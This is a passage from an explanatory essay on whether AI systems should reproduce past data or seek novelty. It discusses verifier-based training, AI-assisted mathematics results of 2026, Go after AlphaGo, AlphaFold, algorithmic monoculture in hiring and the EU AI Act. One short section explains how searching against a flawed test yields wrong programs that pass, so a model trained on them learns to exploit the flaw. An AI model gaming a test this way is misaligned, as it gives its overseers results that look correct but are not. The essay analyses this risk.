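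Training on the successes can also change which answers a model gives. The formula for tuning a model on ratings multiplies each answer's base probability by a factor that depends on its reward. Suppose a question has two familiar wrong answers and one unusual right answer. The table compares a verifier, which gives the right answer a reward of 1 and the others 0, with raters who can't tell which answer is right and have a mild typicality bias (an exponent of 1.3). The penalty *b* for moving away from the base model is 0.1 in both cases.

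| Answer | Base model | After training with the verifier | After training on the ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar, wrong | 90% | 3.9% | 94.6% |
| Less familiar, wrong | 9.9% | 0.4% | 5.4% |
| Unusual, right | 0.1% | 95.7% | 0.01% |

Raters who can check the answers would also reward the right one, so the difference comes from the test, whether a person or a machine applies it. The verifier also adds new information in every round, so a system can train on its own output here without declining like the bell curve refitted to its own samples, although its successful answers may still become less varied.

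Training can only reinforce an answer that the model has produced at least once. If the right answer has a base probability of one in a trillion and the verifier gives no credit for partial progress, the system will probably never find it. A model that tells the same coffee joke five times would waste most of its attempts, so varied answers matter a great deal. Developers can encourage them with an exploration bonus like the one Li and colleagues gave to unusual job applicants.

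### When the test or the question is wrong

A search finds whatever passes the test, including outputs that pass only because the test is flawed. Suppose a company tests computer programs on a set of sample inputs, and one wrong program in 100,000 happens to pass. If only one program in ten million is right, a search through ten million will produce about 100 wrong programs that pass and one right one. Training a model on all of them would teach it to exploit the flaw. A system that tries more programs needs a more reliable test.

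Even a perfect verifier only checks results against the question people chose. A Go program can discover new openings, but it can't work out that a different game would be more interesting. Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2026), in *AI in Science*, describe scientific AI as a tool for searching possible combinations. They treat human judgement as indispensable for other parts of research, such as guessing what might explain an odd observation, especially where data are scarce.

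### Mathematics in late 2026

Mathematics suits this method unusually well because a computer can check a complete proof. Lean, a programming language for writing proofs, checks every step against a small set of logical rules.

AI progress in mathematics was very fast in 2026. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, dates the start to May, when an OpenAI model resolved the fairly well-known Erdős unit distance conjecture. In September, OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the Millennium problems, a short list of the most prestigious problems in mathematics. *Open No More* (2026), a post on Computational Complexity, the blog of computer scientists Lance Fortnow and Bill Gasarch, reports that in early October OpenAI released 722 manuscripts that solved 372 major open problems. The post notes that the AI solved fewer than 10% of the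 problems it was given. A low success rate matters less when a verifier can pick out the successes.

Later in October, AI systems at OpenAI and Anthropic separately refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis. The hypothesis concerns 3-SAT, a logic puzzle in which the task is to determine whether *n* true-or-false variables can be set to meet every condition in a list. Each condition specifies values for three variables and is met if at least one of them has its specified value. Trying all the settings takes about 2ⁿ steps. Faster methods were known, but the hypothesis was that every method needs at least 2^(*cn*) steps for some fixed *c* above zero.

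The OpenAI algorithm gets below that limit. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) gives its running time, leaving out smaller factors, as

2^O(*n* × log log *n* / √(log *n*))

The fraction log log *n* / √(log *n*) approaches zero as *n* grows, so the exponent eventually falls below *cn* for any fixed *c*. A stronger version of the hypothesis is also false. Researchers had used both versions to argue that many other problems are hard. Those arguments no longer hold, although the problems may still be hard for other reasons.

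Anthropic reports in *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) that an internal Claude model found the core of the algorithm on 16 October, using 14 million output tokens and no human input. Anthropic's researchers then worked with Claude to improve the presentation. People had asked in 1999 whether such an algorithm exists. Within days of the announcements, the computer scientists Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali posted simpler proofs.

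The result also shows that a correct answer can have no practical use. The fraction in the exponent shrinks so slowly that it is still 0.97 with a million variables and base-2 logarithms. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that the OpenAI algorithm tries every setting unless the puzzle has at least 2^131071 variables and clauses, a number with more than 39,000 digits. No computer could store such a puzzle. This doesn't weaken the refutation, because the hypothesis was about what happens as *n* grows without limit. But anyone who wanted a faster program for real puzzles would have needed to ask a different question.

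### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns where a certain function equals zero, which determines how closely mathematicians can estimate the number of primes up to a given size. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean.

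The next day, the communities that maintain Lean and Mathlib, its shared library of mathematics, certified the proof as correct. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) sets out what they checked:

- Mathlib already contained a statement of the hypothesis, and experts in Lean and number theory had vetted it.
- Dozens of people compiled the 17 million lines without errors and got the same proof file.
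- Two independent tools confirmed that the theorem Alpöge proved was exactly Mathlib's statement.
- Several independent proof checkers accepted every step. They worked on an inert copy, so malicious code hidden in the original could not have interfered.

These checks address the danger of a faulty verifier. A long search could in principle find a bug in Lean, or prove a statement that only resembles the right one. Two of the checkers also come with a proof, based on set theory, that they can't accept a false statement.

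The machine check established that the theorem is true, but not why. In *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026), the mathematician Michael Rubinstein reports that his own checks succeeded and provides a 265-page guide to the argument, which he wrote with the help of three AI systems. The November draft still relied on thirteen statements that it did not prove. On 25 November, a team at Anthropic working with Claude posted a version of the Lean proof with about 76,000 lines, less than a two-hundredth of the original length, which passed the same kind of checks. The shorter version should help people understand the ideas, but it is still very long.

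Alpöge contributed much more than the question. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes a note in which Alpöge says he chose two ideas that worked together in a simpler setting, then guided the work to the matching situation for the full problem. He writes that Claude then "far outpaced me near the finish line" and made dozens of suggestions that amazed him. Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, argues that current AI could not have found the proof alone. He may be right about this proof, though nobody has tested it. The 3-SAT algorithm is a clear case of a major result that a model reached without such guidance.

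The two results were also unexpected in different ways. Refuting the Exponential Time Hypothesis overturned an assumption that researchers had built on. Most mathematicians already believed the Riemann hypothesis but did not expect a proof so soon. Williams reports that the mathematician Terence Tao had recently suggested 2050 for an AI-assisted proof, and that expert forecasters had given a 10% chance that anyone would solve another Millennium problem by the end of 2026.

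P versus NP, which asks whether problems like 3-SAT can be solved quickly, remains open. Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026) advises readers not to expect AI to settle it soon. Mowshowitz quotes a report that prediction markets now put the chance of a resolution before 2028 above 50%, and considers the jump an overreaction. The forecasts for the Riemann hypothesis make it hard to put much trust in either view.

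### Work that nobody can check automatically

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan describe a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. Williams similarly suggests that a model able to solve the hardest problems in mathematics might still struggle to plan a wedding or produce a podcast.

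The method gives a good reason to expect such a gap. A wedding has no equivalent of a proof checker, and although the couple can say afterwards whether they enjoyed it, a system can't hold 10,000 weddings and learn from the best. If developers use ratings of written plans instead, they are again training on what raters recognise as good. The gap is hard to measure, however, because a task without a verifier also lacks a reliable test of progress. AI systems may therefore be improving faster on open-ended work than they appear to be.

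AI can also extend the range of work that a computer can check, at least in mathematics. Computational Complexity's *Complexity and Lean* (2026) explains that some facts are obvious to a computer scientist but take a lot of work to write in Lean, such as that a program remains reasonably fast after someone adds a few simple operations to it. The post asks why a result from OpenAI's October release had no Lean proof, but OpenAI had supplied one before the post appeared. Laboratory experiments can check answers to some scientific questions, but they are slower and more expensive than checking a proof, so a system can test far fewer candidates.

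### What Go players did after AlphaGo

Go offers the best evidence on how people respond when a machine finds something they overlooked, because professionals have recorded their games for decades. In March 2016, AlphaGo, a program from Google's DeepMind, defeated the champion Lee Sedol. *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2023) analysed 5.8 million moves by professionals between 1950 and 2021, taken from the first 60 moves of each game.

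To measure the quality of a move, the researchers compared it with the move chosen in the same position by KataGo, a later program that also plays better than any human. They compared the estimated chances of winning after each move. If KataGo's move gives a 55% chance and the player's gives 52%, the player loses three points and scores 97 out of 100.

Each game's novelty score was 60 minus the number of the first move that produced a sequence never seen in any earlier game. A game that first departed from the record at move 10 scored 50, and one that did so at move 20 scored 40. Scores are expected to fall over time, because the record keeps growing and players find it harder to do something new early on.

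The quality of Go players' moves had changed little for 66 years, then rose sharply after 2016 and 2017, when AlphaGo won and other strong programs became available. Novelty also rose sharply. Before then, novel moves, meaning those that departed from recorded play, scored 0.61 points lower than other moves, after adjusting for the player and the stage of the game. Afterwards, novel moves improved by 1.11 points and other moves by 0.60, which narrowed the gap to 0.09 points.

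Players could have produced these results by memorising the program's moves, so Shin and colleagues tested that explanation in several ways.

- About 40% of human moves matched KataGo's choice. Quality still rose when the researchers left those moves out.
- By move 21, 99% of games had already departed from every earlier game, so players could not have memorised the positions that followed. Quality also rose in moves 21 to 50.
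- Players responded better even when an opponent had just departed from the program's preferred move.
- Adding 600,000 moves from games between AI players to the earlier record hardly changed the trend in novelty.

These tests make pure memorisation unlikely. The sudden shift after decades of little change also makes AI a much more convincing cause than gradual improvements in training. But every professional had access to the same programs, so the study has no comparison group. Shin and colleagues leave open whether the new moves caused the better decisions.

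Players may also have become both more original compared with the past and more like one another. If every professional had switched to the same new opening, their games would have departed from the record early, raising the novelty score even though they were playing more alike. The score measures novelty relative to earlier games, so it is of little use for detecting homogenisation.

### More papers, on a narrower range of subjects

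Scientists' choices are harder to judge than Go moves because no program can score a research question. In *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists’ impact but contract science’s focus*, Hao, Xu and colleagues (2026) measured how much scientists publish and the range of subjects they cover. They studied 41.3 million papers from 1980 to 2025 in six natural sciences, including biology, medicine and physics, and had a language model read the titles and abstracts to identify which papers used AI.

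Scientists who used AI published 3.02 times as many papers a year as those who did not, and received 4.84 times as many citations. Junior scientists who used it also became research project leaders 1.37 years earlier. But the papers covered a 4.63% narrower range of topics.

Hao and colleagues calculated that last figure by comparing the papers' embeddings, not by counting topics. They drew 1,000 AI papers and 1,000 others from the same field, found the centre of each group, and measured the distance from the centre to the farthest paper. Over 1,000 repetitions, the typical distance was 4.63% shorter for AI papers. This measure depends on the single most remote paper in each sample, but another, based on how evenly papers spread across subjects, also suggested concentration. More than 70% of over 200 subfields had the same pattern.

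Papers that cited the same AI paper cited one another 22% less often than papers that cited the same non-AI paper. Hao and colleagues interpret this as a sign that many scientists gather around popular results without building on each other's work. They found that AI use was concentrated in areas with plenty of data, which seems a likely reason for the narrowing.

The study compares papers that use AI with papers that don't. It doesn't measure whether science as a whole became narrower, and only 0.75% of the papers used AI. Papers that depend on any one tool, such as an electron microscope, would probably also cover less ground than papers that don't. The advantage in output may partly reflect which scientists adopt AI. It remained when the researchers compared scientists with similar early careers, but they acknowledge that they could not fully establish cause. Most of the data also predate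 large language models.

### AlphaFold and the neglected proteins

Hill and Stein (2026), in *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science*, found a shift in the opposite direction after the release of AlphaFold2, a DeepMind system that predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape. Biologists previously had to determine these shapes through experiments. NBER's *AI Tools and Scientific Innovation* notes that an experiment could take months or years, and that predictions for hundreds of thousands of proteins became freely available almost overnight in July 2021.

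Because the release was sudden, Hill and Stein could compare proteins whose structures had been unknown with proteins whose structures had already been solved. Basic research on the previously unsolved proteins rose by 15% to 40% relative to the already solved ones. For example, if papers on the already solved proteins went from 100 to 110 a year and papers on the previously unsolved ones went from 100 to 132, the relative increase would be 20% (1.32 ÷ 1.10).

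This is better evidence of cause than comparing scientists who chose to use AI with those who did not, because the release changed what was available for one group of proteins much more than for the other. It still relies on the assumption that research on both groups would otherwise have followed similar trends. A relative increase also doesn't show how much of the new work was additional and how much replaced work on the solved proteins. *AI predictions and the expansion of scientific frontiers* (Sun, Choi and Yin, 2026) also finds that AlphaFold2 redirected attention within the field, but it studies the same release, so it provides little evidence about other tools.

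Hill and Stein found that biologists kept doing experiments to determine protein structures at nearly the same rate, and seemed to use the predictions to help with them. They found no sign so far that early drug development had moved toward the newly predicted proteins. The benefits may take longer to reach medicine, or companies may have other reasons to prefer familiar targets.

The two findings are compatible because they concern different papers. Hao and colleagues measured the range of papers that use AI, while Hill and Stein measured which proteins biologists study once an AI makes information about them available. A biologist who looks up a predicted structure and then spends a year on experiments may not mention AI in the title or abstract, so the language model would probably classify the paper as non-AI. Scientists can therefore use AI methods mostly where data are plentiful, and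 the results can still help other scientists work where data used to be scarce.

AlphaFold both learned from a large collection of protein structures that biologists had determined by experiment and predicted structures for proteins that had none. A tool that only analyses existing data more quickly would be less likely to open neglected subjects. Agrawal and colleagues expect the benefits of AI to vary between fields and stages of research, with tools like AlphaFold helping a lot and AI helping less in thinking of new questions.

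How scientists use such tools also depends on what their employers reward. If AI lets each person publish more, a department that counts papers encourages scientists to choose subjects where AI produces papers quickly. Computational Complexity's *How Will We Judge?* (2026) quotes a statement by a group of theoretical computer science faculty who want hiring committees to consider at most three of a candidate's works from July 2026 onwards, and to examine more closely how well the candidate understands them. Under that rule, a candidate with thirty AI-assisted papers would have little advantage over one with three good papers.

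## Whether designers should aim at reproduction or novelty

Whether designers should aim at reproduction or novelty depends on the system. A mathematician wants a theorem prover to find something new, while most loan applicants want the lender to treat them as it has treated similar applicants. The choice also depends on the kind of novelty, since a song that is new to one listener carries much less risk than a medical treatment that is new to the world.

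### The case for reproduction

One argument for reproducing expectations is that people usually want what they ask for. Someone who asks a chatbot for a rental contract wants clauses that landlords and courts already recognise, and someone who opens a music app on the way to work may want yesterday's album. A designer who gives them something else overrules them. Data on what people want partly reflect what earlier versions of the system showed them, but this is much more true of clicks than of explicit requests, so the argument is strongest when people say what they want.

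Reproduction also helps a system treat like cases alike. If two applicants have the same qualifications, a screening system that follows an established rule selects both or neither for an interview, while one that explores may select only one as a test. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, Hedden and Raghavan (2026) consider algorithms more likely to improve consistency than to reduce bias.

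A designer can apply a new rule as consistently as an old one, and an old rule can be consistently wrong. Choosing by lot can also be fair. Hedden and Raghavan discuss the philosopher John Broome's view that when people have equal claims to something indivisible, fairness requires giving them equal chances of getting it. Broome would also give some chance to people with slightly weaker claims, but Hedden and Raghavan doubt this because fairness may require giving a job to the best candidate. A test that picks between two equally qualified applicants is therefore much easier to defend than one that passes over a clearly better applicant.

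People can also predict and contest a decision more easily when it follows earlier ones. A rejected tenant can point to a similar tenant whom the landlord accepted, but has no earlier case to cite if the rejection depends on a pattern that nobody had noticed before. However, the tenant mainly needs a reason that someone can check, so this argument supports explanation more than reproduction. A new mathematical proof may surprise everyone and still be easy to check by computer, while the tenant may get no reasons from a neural network that perfectly imitates the landlord's past decisions.

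Finally, reproduction avoids experimenting on people who never agreed to it. Che and Hörner's recommendation scheme works only because viewers can't tell which films are being recommended as tests. Hedden and Raghavan point out that nobody wants to buy a car that is probably worse so that later customers can learn from it.

The best reply is that leaving a rule untested also harms people without their consent, such as good borrowers whom a lender wrongly rejects. This reply is persuasive when the rule rests on little evidence, but not when the lender already has thousands of relevant outcomes. The lender can also test the rule more gently by approving a few people it would normally reject, without rejecting anyone it would normally approve.

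### The case for novelty

The strongest reason to depart from past data is that they contain mistakes. A model that imitates recruiters perfectly will overlook the same good applicants they did. The data also leave some people out altogether. Rios-Sialer (2026) argues in *The Homogenization Problem in LLMs* that generative models amplify the most common patterns in data that already underrepresent minorities, and so lose rare cases that can be especially informative.

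In one of Rios-Sialer's experiments, the language model Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote love stories about a nurse. By default the nurse was a woman, as most nurses are in real life. But even when a story began with a nurse and "his partner", the model sometimes went on to make the nurse a woman, so it failed to follow the text as well as to vary its output.

Novelty alone doesn't correct mistakes. A screening system that picks applicants at random is unusual, but probably worse. A defender of reproduction can argue that designers should correct the data, for example by discounting crimes found in heavily patrolled areas, and then reproduce the corrected version. This works for known errors, but discovering the others requires trying choices that look bad based on the existing data.

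The second argument for novelty is that what users learn can also benefit other people. Concern for shared knowledge also leads Acemoglu and colleagues to propose capping the accuracy of AI advice.

But designers may not need to arrange much exploration. Hedden and Raghavan cite research in which small amounts of randomness, or ordinary differences between people, produce enough. A few adventurous users may be sufficient. This is plausible for music, because listeners can search for songs the service never recommends, but much less plausible for loans, because rejected applicants can't approve their own loan and show the lender was wrong by repaying it.

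A third argument, made by the economist Erik Brynjolfsson in *The Turing Trap* (2022), is that imitation limits what people can gain from AI. The title refers to Alan Turing's proposal to test whether a machine can pass for a human. Brynjolfsson imagines an inventor in ancient Greece who automates all the work of the time, such as herding sheep and making pottery. The Greeks would have had more leisure, but no vaccines or anything else that nobody yet knew how to make.

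Brynjolfsson also argues that a machine that does exactly what workers do can replace them, which reduces their bargaining power and shifts income to its owners. If the machine instead lets workers do something they could not do before, their labour becomes more valuable. He thinks businesses have too much incentive to replace workers, partly because the United States taxes labour more heavily than capital.

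The argument about limited gains is convincing, but copying existing abilities can also be very valuable. A village without a doctor would benefit from a system only as good as an ordinary doctor. The argument about workers supports novelty less directly, because a system that reproduces expert advice can help a novice do more skilled work, and one that discovers new proofs may replace mathematicians. A designer worried about jobs needs to ask how people will use the system, whether or not its outputs are new.

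### What people would endorse on reflection

A third position is that designers should aim for what people would endorse if they had the relevant information and time to think. On this view, a service should sometimes avoid reproducing people's behaviour, because someone who watches celebrity videos at 3 a.m. may wish they were asleep. Some novelty is also unwelcome, since a person can understand what they are missing and still prefer familiar music. Ashton and Franklin's proposal to consider people's meta-preferences is similar.

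A service could ask users the next day whether they were glad they had watched what they did, and train on those answers as well as on clicks. This would probably be an improvement, but the service may have influenced the answers too.

Suppose one news app shows mostly politics and another mostly science. After a year, each group of readers may sincerely say they are glad they developed their interest. Both apps pass the test, so a designer can't use it to choose between them. The problem is worse if people reflect with a sycophantic chatbot, because they may think it is unbiased, as Rathje and colleagues' participants did.

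A designer can reduce this problem by asking people before they use the system, asking similar people who used a different version, and telling users how the system changed their interests before asking whether they approve. None of these methods is decisive, but the same answer from all three is reasonably good evidence. If the answers differ, the designer still has to decide whose judgement should count.

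That decision is even harder when the system affects people other than its user. An employer and a rejected applicant might both reflect carefully and still endorse different hiring rules. Reflective endorsement is therefore a better standard for a music feed than for a hiring tool, where fairness between people also matters.

### When every institution uses the same algorithm

A designer may have good reasons to copy a successful rule, but the effects can change when every institution copies it. Researchers call this shared use algorithmic monoculture, after farms that grow a single crop. A common worry is that one flaw would then affect everyone. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) proved that a shared algorithm can make decisions worse on average even when nothing unexpected happens and the algorithm is more accurate than each firm's own method.

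In the main model, two firms each hire one person from a ranked list of candidates. The firms can use their own recruiters, who make independent mistakes, or an algorithm that gives both firms the same list. They choose in random order, and each hires the highest-ranked candidate still available.

Suppose there are three candidates, worth 100, 50 and 0 to either firm. Each firm's recruiters put the best candidate first 57% of the time, and the algorithm does so 60% of the time. The table shows the average value of the person a firm hires, calculated with the Mallows model, a standard model of ranking errors that Kleinberg and Raghavan use. In this model, each pair of candidates in the wrong order divides a ranking's probability by a fixed factor, here 2 for recruiters and 2.2 for the algorithm.

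| The firm uses | Its rival uses recruiters | Its rival uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Its own recruiters | 62.1 | 61.4 |
| The algorithm | 64.1 | 61.9 |

Each firm gains by using the algorithm, whatever its rival does. But when both use it, each averages 61.9, less than the 62.1 each would average if both used their own recruiters.

This happens because the two firms no longer correct each other's mistakes. If the shared list puts the best candidate last, neither firm hires that person. When the firms use separate recruiters, one firm may still hire a candidate the other wrongly ranked last. In this example, the best candidate goes without a job 12.4% of the time with the shared algorithm and 11.6% with separate recruiters, even though the algorithm is more accurate.

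The loss is small, and it occurs only when the algorithm puts the best candidate first between about 59.3% and 60.5% of the time. Above that range, sharing the algorithm would be better than using separate recruiters. Below it, a firm whose rival used the algorithm would do better with its own recruiters. Kleinberg and Raghavan report a loss of about 4% in another example, and one of about 0.2% with three firms, whose average fell from 0.552 to 0.551. They also show that under a different standard model of ranking errors, sharing an algorithm makes no difference in itself.

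Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos (2026) prove a limit on the loss in *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture*. (This is Robert Kleinberg; the 2021 paper is by Jon Kleinberg.) When each firm chooses its best source of advice given what the others use, the total value of the people hired is at least half of what the best possible choice of sources would produce. In the proof, if rivals have hired the people a firm would have hired under the best arrangement, the value of those people still counts toward the total. If those people are still available, the firm could get at least their value on average by switching its source of advice. Since no firm would gain by switching, the total can't fall below half.

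The limit applies to any number of firms and sources, but losing half would still be very bad. The limit is also tight, meaning no better guarantee is possible. In an example where the loss is nearly half, only two candidates are any good. One source always ranks the better one first and everyone else at random, so firms tend to choose that source and almost always miss the other good candidate.

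The guarantee also requires each source to be at least as likely to put any two people in the right order as in the wrong order, however it ranks everyone else. The guarantee is weaker for biased sources, and if the wrong order can be up to twice as likely as the right one, the best total could be five times what firms achieve. Employers often worry about this kind of systematic bias. The small losses in the worked examples are more reassuring than the general guarantee, though they also come from simple models.

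Firms can also respond to a shared score by avoiding one another's choices. In *Strategic Hiring under Algorithmic Monoculture* (Baek, Bastani and Chen, 2026), every firm sees the same estimate of each applicant's chance of passing an interview. Suppose two firms can each interview one person, and the top two applicants have chances of 90% and 80%. If both firms interview the top applicant and would reach the same verdict on them, they make 0.9 hires between them on average. If one firm interviews the second applicant instead, they make 1.7 on average.

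A firm that expects its rival to interview the top applicant therefore has good reason to choose the other one. Baek and colleagues prove that when many firms each hold few interviews, this brings the number of hires close to what a central planner could achieve. But a firm needs to know which applicants its rivals are interviewing, and learning this from its own records could take hundreds of observations. The researchers conclude that the hiring platform should show firms how many others are interviewing each applicant.

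Hedden and Raghavan, one of whom co-wrote the 2021 paper, reject the common objection that monoculture shuts more people out of work. If 100 people apply for 90 jobs, ten will be left without one whether the firms use one algorithm or ninety. With one algorithm, a person the first firm narrowly rejects may top the next firm's list, because the first firm's choice is no longer available. Ninety algorithms don't guarantee protection for a minority either, since a person can come second on every list and still not get a job. A single algorithm may also make discrimination easier to detect.

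They take objections about information more seriously. Suppose a new kind of applicant succeeds 60% of the time, while the usual kind is known to succeed 50% of the time. An employer tries five of the new kind and stops if fewer than half succeed, which happens by chance 32% of the time. If three employers each try five and keep separate records, the chance that all three stop is about 3%. If they pool the 15 results and decide together, the chance is 21%. Separate records can therefore make it more likely that at least one employer keeps trying the new kind.

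Hedden and Raghavan prove a similar result for people who choose whatever has done best so far. Over a long enough period, several groups with separate records are more likely than one group with a shared record to produce the data that show which of two options is better. In their hiring simulations, separate algorithms also chose better people than a single algorithm of the same quality. But a single algorithm that combined all the information of the separate ones chose even better people, and was about as good at producing knowledge.

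Combining them may be impractical, because employers would have to share what their recruiters know. The benefit of separate algorithms is also smaller in practice than in the models, since algorithms trained on similar data tend to make similar mistakes. On balance, the hiring results support keeping some independent judgement and exploration, but only weakly support banning shared algorithms.

These results depend on a fixed number of jobs. Courts have no similar limit on how many defendants they can classify as dangerous, so a mistake they share could harm one person repeatedly without giving anyone else an opportunity. Hedden and Raghavan leave criminal justice to future work.

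### What EU law requires

The European Union's AI Act regulates some feedback loops directly. According to the European Commission's *Article 15* page, developers of high-risk systems that "continue to learn after being placed on the market or put into ..." must "eliminate or reduce as far as possible the risk of possibly biased outputs influencing ...". They must also ensure that any such loops are "duly addressed with appropriate mitigation measures".

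These requirements do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by the safety laws listed in Annex I. According to the National Law Review, the Annex III uses include employment, credit assessment and law enforcement, and the original date for them was 2 August 2026. Most systems already in use by those dates will be covered only if their design changes significantly afterwards, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

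Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to perform consistently throughout their life, which may discourage experiments, but it doesn't require designers to aim at either reproduction or novelty. Some exploration could count as an appropriate mitigation measure, because an employer may need it to find out whether its hiring screen is biased.

The wording is also open to dispute. A company might freeze its model for a year and then replace it with one trained on that year's decisions. The feedback loop would be slower but otherwise the same, yet the company could argue that neither model continued to learn while in use. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) identifies legal problems and shortcomings in the article's provisions more generally.

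The 2026 regulation makes some biases easier to find. Under strict conditions, organisations that use high-risk systems may now process sensitive personal data, such as data on ethnicity, to detect and correct bias, "especially where data outputs influence inputs for future operations". This provision does not require them to look for bias.

### Four questions for a designer

The arguments for reproduction and novelty depend on facts that differ between systems. A designer can learn a lot by asking four questions.

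- Can someone check a new result? Without a reliable test, a designer can't tell a discovery from a mistake.
- Who bears the cost of a failed result? People can accept risks for themselves more easily than a company can justify imposing risks on others.
- Is the past a sound guide? Past data are less useful if earlier decisions determined which outcomes anyone observed, or if the world has changed.
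- Does the output return as data? If it does, the designer needs some records that the system has not influenced.

The table applies these questions to five systems.

| System | Can someone check a new result? | Who bears the cost of failure? | Is the past a sound guide? | Does the output return as data? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Music feed | Yes, by listening | Mostly the listener | Fairly good for current tastes | Yes, as plays |
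| Hiring screen | Slowly, and only for people who get a chance | Applicants and the employer | Often poor for people whom recruiters overlooked | Yes, as interview and work records |
| Criminal risk score | Only partly, after release | Defendants and possible victims | Poor where arrests reflect patrols | Yes, as court and police records |
| Writing assistant | The writer can judge quality but not originality | The writer, readers and other writers | Good for conventions, less so for ideas | Often, as published text and ratings |
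| Theorem prover | Yes, by computer | Mostly whoever pays for computing | Good for methods, not for open answers | Yes, as checked proofs |

If a music feed plays an unfamiliar song that the listener dislikes, the listener can skip it and loses only a few minutes. The service can therefore include some unfamiliar songs, as long as people can still get familiar music when they ask for it. It should also keep some plays that did not come from recommendations, so that its designers can see what people choose for themselves. Reasonable people would disagree about how many unfamiliar songs to include and whether to label them as experiments. Labelling them is more honest, but listeners might skip the labelled songs, and then designers would learn little. People could also disagree about whether the service owes unknown musicians a chance to be heard.

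A hiring screen needs more caution, because an experimental interview may take a place from someone else. The employer can avoid this by paying for a few extra interviews. It can offer them to applicants whose prospects are most uncertain, and record why it chose them so that later versions of the screen can use the results properly. The evidence from Li and colleagues makes this worth trying, though it is not conclusive. If the employer can't add interviews, people could reasonably disagree about whether a better chance of finding overlooked applicants justifies passing over someone with a slightly higher score.

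A criminal risk score estimates the chance that a defendant will commit another offence or fail to return to court. Courts can observe what people do after release, but not what a detained person would have done if released. Detaining low-risk people to gather data would be indefensible, and releasing high-risk people at random could endanger others. Researchers can sometimes gather evidence more safely by comparing similar defendants randomly assigned to strict and lenient judges, as Li and colleagues did with recruiters. The scoring rule should be stable and open to challenge, but it should not simply reproduce arrest records. Even then, some people would reject any score that detains a person for something they have not done, while others would accept one shown to be more accurate and less biased than judges.

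A writing assistant has to both reproduce what people expect and produce something new. A contract needs standard wording, but a novelist may need a plot idea that the assistant isn't giving everyone else. The assistant can follow conventions and the writer's own style, but offer several different ideas when the request is open-ended. Writers can't see how often other people receive the same suggestion, so the developer is better placed to measure this. It is harder to decide what to do for people who are happy with the typical answer. One designer might respect their choice, while another might give them more variety because their writing affects readers and may become training data. Both positions seem reasonable when the added variety hardly affects the individual writer.

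The case for aiming at results that are new to the world is clearest for theorem provers, because a computer can reject false proofs and a failed attempt mostly just wastes computing time. People can still disagree about which problems deserve that time, and about whether developers should use it to find more proofs or to make existing ones understandable. Millions of lines of checked code may satisfy a mathematician who wants to know whether a statement is true, but one who wants to know why it is true would rather have a shorter proof of an older result.
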